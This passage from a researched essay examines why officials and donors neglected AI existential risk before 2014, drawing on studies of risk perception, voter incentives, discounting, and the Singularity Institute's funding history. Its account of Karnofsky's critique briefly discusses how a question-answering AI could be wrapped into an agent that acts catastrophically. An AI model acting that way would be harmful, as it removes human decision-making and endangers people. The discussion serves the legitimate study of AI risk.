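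The most direct description of officials' reactions dates from February 2015, after the period covered here. David Atkins, a contributing writer for the Washington Monthly and an elected member of the Democratic National Committee, wrote that when AI comes up with most policy experts, "eyes start to roll". He thought they treated it as a "crackpot concern" and left it to "nerds too nerdy even for politics". Gates, Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had all expressed concern by then, and Atkins quoted Gates and Musk to show that the worry was respectable. If he was right, their concern had not yet made the subject safe to raise in Washington.

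Atkins named no officials and described no particular conversation, so his account is anecdotal. He also conflated worries about superintelligence with worries about lost jobs. His explanation for the eye-rolling was mostly political. Religious conservatives doubted that people could create a humanlike mind, fiscal conservatives cared more about the current quarter's earnings, and liberals preferred to blame the rich, rather than technology, for threats to middle-class jobs. On this account, the ridicule came largely from politicians' lack of interest, and ending it would not have given them a reason to act.

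*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the official White House transcript for March 30, 2023, shows a reporter asking whether the government would regulate AI, now that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" had warned of profound risks. Jean-Pierre answered seriously, citing principles that the administration had published the previous October. The reporter then quoted an expert from MIRI, who had written that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She repeated that a "comprehensive process" was under way, and a little later she thanked him "for the drama". The next reporter apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic".

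The laughter is easy to overinterpret. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News, and he had phrased his question as a joke. The more serious topic was an American whom Russia had just detained. Jean-Pierre had also laughed at a question about baseball a minute earlier, and during the exchange about AI she said, "We are taking this very seriously." Still, she gave a straight answer about "profound risks" and laughed when Doocy mentioned everyone dying. An official who wanted to raise AI risk honestly in 2005 would have had to talk about everyone dying, without a thousand signatures to point to.

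The exchange also shows that a government can work on AI even when the subject draws a few laughs. The administration already had principles for AI and a process for developing policy, and it kept both. Ridicule probably did more harm when no such process existed and somebody had to propose one.

### Whether science fiction helped or hurt

Science fiction may also have helped the advocates. Climate scientists had to explain what a greenhouse gas was, but anyone who had seen *The Terminator* already knew the idea of a machine turning on its makers. Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defense institute, wrote that he was "continually struck" by how much the *Terminator* films influenced the debate on autonomous weapons. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if films had not prepared them to.

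Both views assume that fiction has a large effect. According to *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study of the campaign against autonomous weapons, scholars often asserted that popular culture shapes global policy but rarely examined the link with observational data.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter later ran an experiment on the question, which they described in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

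Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. The link doesn't show that films changed their minds, since people who watch many such films may differ from others in other ways. When asked to explain their views in their own words, most people gave moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

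This is evidence against both views, because reminding people of science fiction neither frightened most of them nor led them to dismiss the danger. The stigma theory would predict that they would dismiss it. But the respondents were ordinary citizens answering an anonymous survey, so they had no reputation at stake. A senator might privately be unmoved by the *Terminator* comparison and still dread seeing it in a headline. Carpenter reported from an earlier survey that the phrase "killer robots" did not change public opinion but did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign. Autonomous weapons are also an easier subject than superintelligence, because people can picture them as an extension of existing drones.

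*Does tomorrow ever come?*, a survey of British filmgoers, is more troubling for the advocates. It examined the effect of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the climate suddenly shifts into a new ice age. After seeing it, viewers were significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, and many said they strongly wanted to act. But they had trouble telling the science from the drama, and their belief that climate change would cause extreme events fell. They also lacked information about what they could do.

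A disaster film can therefore make people more worried about a problem in general while making its worst outcomes seem less believable. This may still help the case for acting on climate change, because the moderate outcomes are serious enough to justify action, but it would hurt the case for acting on AI risk, which rests entirely on the extreme outcome. The survey measured only short-term effects on people who had chosen to see one film, and nobody knows whether decades of robot films had a similar effect. If they did, the public of the 2000s would have been vaguely uneasy about AI but sure that nothing like *The Terminator* could happen.

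### Whether a prestigious messenger helps

If stigma kept people quiet, a warning from someone too eminent to ridicule should have helped. Field's survey of AI experts came closest to testing this. Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts: a passage by Russell; an excerpt from Joy's *Wired* essay; an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future; or an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about."

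The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews that a short reading will not change. Only 87 people got past the reading, a little over 20 for each text, so the test could also have missed a moderate effect. The passages differ in their arguments as well as their authors, so Russell's better rating may have had nothing to do with his standing.

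Newcomers to the debate seem easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Of the people who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The median estimate for all participants afterward was 70 percent.

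The attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI killing everyone, and one of the two researchers had written the book under discussion. There was no comparison group, so the results cannot show whether the argument, the speakers or the Harvard setting changed people's minds. The results do suggest that hearing the case in person, with time for objections, can persuade people who are new to it. Most leaders of the 2000s were new to it, and very few ever heard it this way.

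A better experiment would give legislators or donors the same argument, attributed to either a famous or an obscure person, and measure both what they believed and what they would be willing to say in public. No one appears to have done this for AI risk, so the claim that a few more famous names would have ended the silence before 2014 remains a guess.

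## Why office-holders gain little from acting on rare and distant dangers

A legislator who believed the warning about AI and did not mind being ridiculed would still have gained little by acting on it. Voters would not have noticed the benefit, other countries would have shared it, and nobody could have punished the legislator for inaction until decades later, if at all. The same obstacles apply to almost any catastrophe that has never happened.

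### Wiener's "uncommons"

In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, each person gains by taking more of a shared resource, and together they ruin it. Societies can learn from experience to stop this. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thought rare catastrophes were a separate problem, because people get no chance to learn from them. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) traced their neglect to three main causes: the unavailability heuristic (people remember no example that would make the danger seem real), mass numbing (very large numbers of deaths leave them unmoved) and underdeterrence (the threat of punishment does too little to discourage whoever is running the risk).

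Underdeterrence is easiest to see in a company. A factory owner who could be sued over an explosion has a reason to install better valves. If the explosion would also kill everyone who could sue or hear the case, the threat of a lawsuit no longer provides that reason. Officials have a similarly weak incentive to prevent even smaller disasters, because a minister who ignores a danger 25 years away will probably have retired when it arrives. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) concludes that politicians have too little reason to think about exotic risks, since they are very unlikely to face scrutiny later for ignoring them.

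Wiener also expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about familiar, frightening risks. AI risk in the 2000s fits Wiener's expectation only if the experts are people who study catastrophes, since most AI researchers were calm about it. An official facing an ordinary "uncommons" risk could at least have expected the relevant scientists to press for action.

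### Dangers nobody remembers

The idea behind the unavailability heuristic comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In their best-known test, they asked whether certain letters appear more often in first or third place in English words. R is more common in third place, but most people get it wrong because words that begin with R are easier to recall. Yudkowsky (2008) used this experiment to explain why people misjudge risks, so at least one advocate was already thinking about the problem.

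As late as 1998, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer could find only one published replication of the result, a one-page article, although almost every textbook on cognitive psychology cited the original. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, has since recorded a successful one from 2016, with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that the feeling of ease itself changes people's judgments. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that selective publication could account for all 200 of the significant results supporting that claim.

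In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes, probably because newspapers overreport the first kind and underreport the second. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the answers of 74 of their participants along with two later datasets, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the American estimates were skewed in the same way. The best predictor of people's estimates, apart from the true figures, was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew.

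If people also judge new dangers by whether someone they know has died from them, more news stories about rogue machines would have done little to help the advocates, since nobody knew anyone killed by such a machine. But the studies covered familiar causes of death with yearly statistics, and people may judge an unprecedented danger differently.

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) found that flood insurance purchases in the United States jumped in the year after a flood and then fell steadily back to their old level. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with an area that did, the increase was a third as large. People therefore respond to disasters they have only seen on television, but more weakly, and they soon forget. Before 2014, no AI disaster had prompted even a brief response of this kind.

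Professional analysts can also make the mistake of inferring future risks only from past experience. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Lucretius problem" and argues that it still hampers the analysis of risks from advanced AI. A civil servant who asked in 2005 how often AI had caused a catastrophe would have been correctly told "never", but that would have been almost no help in judging the risk from a machine that did not yet exist.

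### Numbness to large numbers

Advocates of work on AI risk often stressed that everyone might die, but psychologists have reason to doubt that this adds much to an appeal. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small developing country choosing between programs of about equal cost. Two of the programs would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each with a program for roads or jobs at home, on a scale from -6 to +6, where positive numbers favored the refugees. The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large one -0.20, although most students understood that both programs would save the same number of people. When the researchers then asked them to compare the two camps directly, 44 percent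 chose the small one as the better place to save lives and 14 percent chose the large one.

In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to one camp at a time, and again thought it did more good in small camps. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated both studies with 4,799 people in all. The second study replicated twice, but the first failed to replicate three times, and each time people preferred the program that saved a smaller share of the camp. The effect evidently depends on how researchers ask the question.

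The way a death toll is presented also affects how large it seems. In an earlier experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe, the perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, so a war that killed ten times as many people seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers expressed the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that perceived size grew almost in proportion to deaths.

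The experiment closest to a politician's situation is recent and small. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine being a British minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several projects to save people from floods. For domestic projects, they gave an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five, and £721 per person to save 32. The total for 32 people was about £23,000, less than twice the amount for one. Few participants reached the £100,000 limit, so it does not explain the pattern.

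Some researchers claim that people give most when there is a single victim. *Compassion Fade* reports that charity was greatest for one child in need, but *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one victim and those about many.

Most of these studies also concern strangers, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten the people judging it. *The Risks We Dread* predicts that people's fear for their own community rises as the possible death toll goes from 10 to 100, then stays about the same at 1,000. If so, advocates would have gained little by telling a senator that a machine might kill billions instead of thousands. But numbness to large numbers cannot be the main reason for leaders' silence, because it explains only why AI risk did not get much more attention than smaller dangers, when in fact it got much less.

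### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied whether American voters reward politicians for preventing harm. For each county, they combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, which helps people after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. Their model compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for nationwide swings, so a county's usual politics or weather could not explain the results.

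Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending also favored relief, which received an average of $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

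Preparedness spending nevertheless saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. When they included benefits in later years, allowing for interest and the projects' gradual wear, the figure rose to about $15. These are averages, and a government that had already paid for its best projects would get less from the next one. Even so, they calculated that spending $1 more per person on preparedness in the 2000 cycle would have left the country about $4 billion better off.

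Simple impatience does not seem to explain the voters' behavior. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when they were large or began and ended within a single presidential term. The form of the help mattered more, since relief that went directly to individuals won votes and collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form.

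Research on AI safety would have had both features that earned no votes, because it prevents harm instead of compensating for it and gives nobody a direct payment. A president who funded it in 2005 could have expected no more gratitude than for funding a levee, and fewer people would have known about it.

Presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported them, which may explain part of the link between relief and votes, although Healy and Malhotra controlled for each county's previous vote. Their estimates for Senate elections were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion about legislators.

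Voters do sometimes support prevention. After September 2001, the government invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger can see. In January 2005, California's water department warned that the Central Valley's flood defenses were a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won easily even in Los Angeles County, which most of the projects would not protect.

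A disaster in one state had persuaded people in another, but such concern can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

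A federal program called Project Impact suggests that politicians may not have to wait for a disaster to win votes. In the late 1990s, it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share of the Democrats, who then held the White House, held up 1.9 percentage points better in the counties involved than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The program would also have been hard to copy for AI, since no town was more exposed to the danger than any other.

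### One measure seen from three positions

A country that prevents a worldwide catastrophe pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Economists call this a public good, because nobody can exclude the countries that did not pay. Each government therefore has a reason to let another act first, which is known as free riding. Discounting shrinks the benefit further. It converts future sums into today's money, on the grounds that money invested now would grow. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the yearly discount rate.

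An example with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a catastrophe could begin in 20 years and would do $1,000 trillion of harm. One country can pay $2 billion now for a measure that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The expected benefit to the world in year 20 is $100 billion. The country would suffer 5 percent of the harm, so its own expected benefit is $5 billion.

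| Whose benefit counts | Value today at 3% | Value today at 5% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | $55.4 billion | $37.7 billion | $2 billion |
| The country | $2.8 billion | $1.9 billion | $2 billion |
| A politician, within a four-year term | $0 | $0 | $2 billion of public money |

The measure is worth between 19 and 28 times its cost to the world as a whole. Its benefit to the country alone is narrowly more than the cost at a discount rate of 3 percent and narrowly less at 5 percent. If twenty equally exposed countries agreed to split the cost, each would pay $100 million for a benefit of about $2 billion or more. Without such an agreement, each would do best if another country paid.

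The politician bears the burden in this term, and the benefit comes 16 years after the term ends. Suppose the politician can keep running and has a 60 percent chance of winning each election. The politician would need five wins in a row to still be in office after year 20, and the chance of that is about 8 percent. Politicians who care about the country's future, as Sherman seems to have done, would use the country's figures instead of their own.

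With a delay of 45 years, Colvin's estimate for superhuman intelligence, the country's benefit falls to $1.3 billion at 3 percent and less than $0.6 billion at 5 percent, so the measure fails at both rates. It also fails at both if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 100,000, although the world would still gain. Nobody in 2005 could have said which of these probabilities was closer to the truth.

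The answer is different for a cheap program. Most advocates were asking for research, and a $2 million program with the same effect would be worth hundreds of times its cost to the country that paid for it, even if every other country rode free. Free riding therefore explains the lack of limits on AI better than it explains the lack of research grants. Limits would have been expensive, and a country that adopted them alone might have fallen behind its rivals, as Peterson warned Congress about nanotechnology.

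In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue more broadly that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. Governments would not need to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If they are right, many officials could have justified action on AI risk with methods they already used, provided they accepted some estimate of its probability. American agencies had little help in making such estimates. As late as 2022, Phillips-Robins, in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, was proposing to add guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the government's instructions for cost-benefit analysis.

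### Dangers that governments did address

Weak incentives explain at most part of the silence on AI, because they also apply to dangers governments took seriously. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic benefits countries that did not contribute, and a politician gets little credit for a war or an outbreak that never happens. Yet governments signed nuclear treaties, Britain put pandemics on its National Risk Register, and many countries adopted climate policies. Those efforts may have been too small, as one would expect from Healy and Malhotra's results, but they had staff and budgets, while AI risk had almost none.

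The lack of a past disaster holds up better as an explanation in this comparison than discounting or free riding. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and doctors could point to the influenza of 1918, but AI had no comparable example. Such an example is not strictly necessary, however, since fear of self-copying machines helped to bring about the House hearing of 2003 even though they had never harmed anyone.

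Electoral incentives also stayed much the same while governments' behavior changed. American presidents served four-year terms in both 2003 and 2023, but by 2023 the White House had a policy on AI. Short terms may have made politicians slow to take up the subject, but something else must have changed their minds. Nor can elections explain why people who never faced one stayed silent. Gates had no voters to please and could have funded a large AI safety research program without any legislature's approval.

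## Wealthy donors and company executives

In any year before 2012, a $1 million donation would have at least doubled the Singularity Institute's income. Thousands of people could have given that much without having to win an election or persuade a committee. Nobody seems to have done so, and the largest known gift before 2014 was worth about $500,000.

### What the Singularity Institute received

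The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after it gained tax-exempt status, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took in less than $100,000 in each year from 2002 through 2004, the limit at the time for the short tax return it filed, and ended 2004 with about $32,000. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's examination of the institute's tax returns through 2009, found that donations grew markedly from 2006, when a few large donors arrived.

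Peter Thiel, a cofounder of the payment company PayPal, was the most important of them. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr. gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. The outsider had expected many small donors and was surprised by how much the institute relied on a few large ones. In a February 2011 interview with the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky, the institute's staff put its income at $500,000 to $700,000 a year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011).

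Exact figures for 2010 to 2013 come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits' tax filings.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |

The institute's income over the four years was about $5.2 million, but not all of it came from people worried about AI. In 2011, nearly 30 percent of its income ($282,134) came from its programs, mainly from tickets to the Singularity Summit. Asset sales brought in another $698,000 in 2012 and 2013, around the time the institute sold the Summit.

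MIRI raised about $1.66 million in its fundraising year from March 2013 to February 2014, and more than half of it came from three donors. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Jed McCaleb, a developer of the Ripple payment system, gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP. Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, gave $100,000. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists all-time totals of $1,627,000 from Thiel's foundation, now a past supporter, and $1,631,447 from Tallinn.

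For comparison, in 2008 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation committed about $500 million over five years to ClimateWorks, a new funder of work to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about 109 times the Singularity Institute's income in 2010. This was only one foundation's commitment, so total climate philanthropy exceeded total giving for AI risk by a wider margin still, even with the Oxford institute's budget included.

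### How donors came to the subject

In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited record of a phone call and follow-up emails, Tallinn said the institute was the first group to bring the danger to his attention. He put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared his attitude to that of someone with a terminal disease, who is trying to stay alive and does not much care whether the research has other uses.

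It is less clear how Thiel became involved. Journalists have reported that he met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit whose president had testified to Congress about nanotechnology. Thiel may not have shared the fears of the organization he funded. After watching him speak at the Singularity Summits, Karnofsky thought that Thiel wanted innovation to go faster, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that superhuman AI would be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected that Thiel gave money because of the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology in general.

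Early in 2014, MIRI asked almost everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it. Of the roughly 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and 4 named his Harry Potter fan fiction. About 70 percent had therefore found MIRI through his online writing. MIRI reported that it remained "very difficult" to win donors who had not already spent a lot of time with such ideas, so wealthy people who did not read these blogs were unlikely to become donors. It planned to steer new contacts toward the communities around Yudkowsky's writing before asking them for money.

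### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky, a cofounder of GiveWell, did read them. GiveWell is a nonprofit that studies charities and recommends a few, and its audience kept asking him about the institute. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he thought the institute was a poor place to donate. In May 2012 he explained why at length on Less Wrong, where the institute's own supporters would read it.

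Karnofsky began with the institute's plan to work out a theory of "Friendly" goals that would make a superhuman AI safe. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built such an AI, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had got 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if anyone switched it on. Cryptographers still regularly find errors in proofs that a system is secure, despite decades of practice, and nobody would have comparable experience with a theory of friendliness. He thought plans this complicated usually fail unless people can try them on a small scale and correct them. If he was right, there was reason to doubt the institute's plan, and superhuman AI was more dangerous than the institute thought.

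His best-known argument was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He used Google Maps as his example. It considers possible routes, scores them and shows the best one, and then the driver decides what to do. He called such a program a tool, and contrasted it with an agent, which acts for itself. Both begin with the same calculation:

1. Given the existing data D, work out which action A would maximize some quantity P.
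2. An agent then carries out A. A tool reports A to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't include bringing about a particular outcome. He said nearly all existing software worked this way or could easily be set up to. If programmers could write the step of working out what to do separately from the instruction to act, they could leave out that instruction, and a superhuman tool might then help them solve the problem of making AI friendly. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

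In 2011, Tallinn argued that a powerful question-answering system would be unstable, because anyone could attach a simple "master" program that kept asking it what to do and then did it. His example was a program that asked for the best data to send over the internet to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless somebody connects the two, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person.

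Yudkowsky first replied in the comments under Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He accepted that designing an AI as a tool might make some difference to safety. But he thought that most possible designs for a very powerful AI were deadly, and that calling a design a tool did not make it much easier to find one that wasn't. A commenter who worked as a system administrator said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably he let them act without asking him, because their purpose was to save him work.

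The administrator made the stronger argument in this exchange. People who buy software want it to do work for them, so companies have a strong commercial reason to remove the human from the second step, and AI companies have since done much the same with language models. Still, Karnofsky was right that the institute had assumed its conclusion. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, had read a draft and conceded that the institute had not given a clear written answer to the point about tools.

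Karnofsky also thought that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific developments. Specialized programs might change the world so much before any superhuman AI arrived that theories from 2012 would be useless. AI might also become safer as it became more capable, since programmers judged the intelligence of a system like Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it was helpful. He thought there was an over 90 percent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. On the phone call with Tallinn, he had compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

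### The organization's record

Karnofsky's complaints about the institute as an organization would have worried an ordinary foundation more than his views on AI. In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Few impressive people had endorsed its arguments. Its staff and supporters seemed to think they were more rational than other people, but he saw no achievements to back this up. Its core staff also seemed to spend more time on blog posts and "rationality training" than on AI. According to the interview notes from February 2011, Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, was also planning a panel of recognized experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

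He also said the institute avoided tests it might fail. He had suggested that it develop useful products along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, to bring in money and prove that its ideas worked. Tallinn answered that this was like demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other application. His reply is fair about what ultimately matters, but it leaves donors with no way to tell whether a group is making progress.

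The institute accepted most of the criticism. Muehlhauser agreed with the complaints about its past competence and wrote that when he took over and telephoned its advisers, most said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. It had since combined its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it, and that donors' money had kept it alive until it could hire Muehlhauser. Another commenter had seen several young charities, including national branches of Wikipedia's parent organization, take years to learn the same basic lessons. That makes the institute's failings look more ordinary, but it is unlikely to have persuaded a foundation to fund the institute while it learned.

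### Small probabilities and huge stakes

Some of the institute's supporters had told Karnofsky that its record didn't matter much, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity would be worth the money. For example, a donation with a one in a billion chance of saving seven billion people would save an expected seven lives, which looks better than a donation to a charity that is certain to save one.

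Karnofsky rejected this argument. He had written earlier that nobody should take such a product at face value when the numbers in it are guesses, because most charities do a modest amount of good and a spectacular estimate is more likely to be a mistake. In the simplest version of this reasoning, the true values of charities follow a bell curve around zero with variance s², and the error in an estimate e follows a bell curve with variance v. The best corrected estimate is then

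e × s² / (s² + v).

If s² is 1, a careful estimate of 10 with v also equal to 1 shrinks to 5. A wild estimate of 1,000 that could easily be wrong by 1,000 has a v of one million, so it shrinks to about 0.001.

The result depends on the bell curve, under which enormously valuable opportunities are practically impossible. A donor who thinks a few causes are thousands of times better than the rest would shrink the estimate much less. But the argument from tiny probabilities was not the institute's own. Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar also rejected it, and Tallinn, whose estimate was at least 10 percent, did not need it. So this part of the critique addressed how supporters defended the institute, and it gave no reason to dismiss the danger.

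Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably serve its mission better than giving. But he called reducing the risk of human extinction "a relatively high-potential cause" and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for better organizations that might appear later.

### How Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy changed position

GiveWell's project for causes outside international aid, its usual field, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. The new organization was funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky kept studying AI there. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013) show that in October 2013 he was still asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who at the institute was doing what.

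By 2016 he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of the problem. He now saw at least a 10 percent chance that, within 20 years, AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had. Open Philanthropy made AI risk one of its main priorities. That August it announced a grant of about $5.6 million for a new center at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, the textbook author. It also gave MIRI $500,000 that year, while stating that it still had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

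Russell's center received about eleven times as much as MIRI, which had been working on the problem for sixteen years. Karnofsky had accepted the cause well before he came to support MIRI. Open Philanthropy later made larger grants to MIRI, giving $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Its total has reached $15.9 million, nearly ten times what Thiel's foundation gave.

Between 2012 and 2016, deep learning made AI look much more capable, Russell and other respected researchers began to take the danger seriously, and the institute repaired its management. We can't tell from the order of events which of these mattered most to Karnofsky. But his case is evidence against ridicule being the main reason donors stayed away. He had taken the subject seriously since 2010, and for about five years he moved no large sums because he did not think the people asking could use them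 well.

### Why foundations had little to fund

Large foundations usually look for grantees with a record, reliable accounts and results they can check within a few years. The Singularity Institute could offer very little of this. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists independent reviews of its accounts beginning with 2012 and full audits beginning with 2016. Karnofsky found few measurable targets in the institute's strategic plan beyond basic ones, such as designing a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers.

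MIRI began applying for grants only in late 2013. In the conversation that October, Muehlhauser described the effort as "trying out grant writing to see if that works". By the following February, MIRI had received no grants except free advertising from Google. So for thirteen years, the big foundations probably never received a proposal from the institute to turn down.

The institute couldn't have spent a large grant quickly. Tallinn, one of its most committed supporters, told Karnofsky in 2011 that it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. In 2013 the institute spent only about 40 percent of its income. Early in 2014 it had three full-time researchers working on friendly AI and was just starting to describe the open questions clearly enough for outsiders to work on them. A foundation that preferred another group would have had few choices, since Tallinn knew of only two to five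 in the world, depending on how one counted.

Carl Shulman, who had written papers for the institute, described a further obstacle in a reply to *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a critical post on Less Wrong. He argued that dangers to all of humanity mostly get attention because of their smaller and likelier versions. Governments pay for research on engineered diseases because a germ might kill thousands, and the same research gives some protection against one that might kill everybody. In the 2000s AI had no smaller version that worried people much. Health foundations had their usual reasons to work on pandemics, but no foundation had such a reason to work on runaway machines. Shulman thought the ethics of military drones might provide one.

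The post accused the institute of overconfidence. The institute had published no careful comparison between work on AI and work on nuclear war or other dangers, and the post warned that claims people find unbelievable drive them away from the whole subject. Its author added in 2014 that the criticism no longer applied.

The shortage of good grantees explains why a foundation with no special interest in AI did nothing, but not why no foundation tried to create new grantees. Hewlett wanted an organization that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on climate change, so it helped to start one. In January 2015 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had begun warning publicly about AI, gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found the year before, invited proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied, and that summer the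 institute awarded 37 of them about $7 million, including about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Many of the recipients were university researchers who had never worked for an AI risk organization.

A similar offer in 2005 would probably have drawn fewer and weaker applications, because AI was less advanced and the subject less respectable. Still, most academics will consider a new topic if someone funds it. The field was small partly because it had no money and nobody with money was convinced enough to build it.

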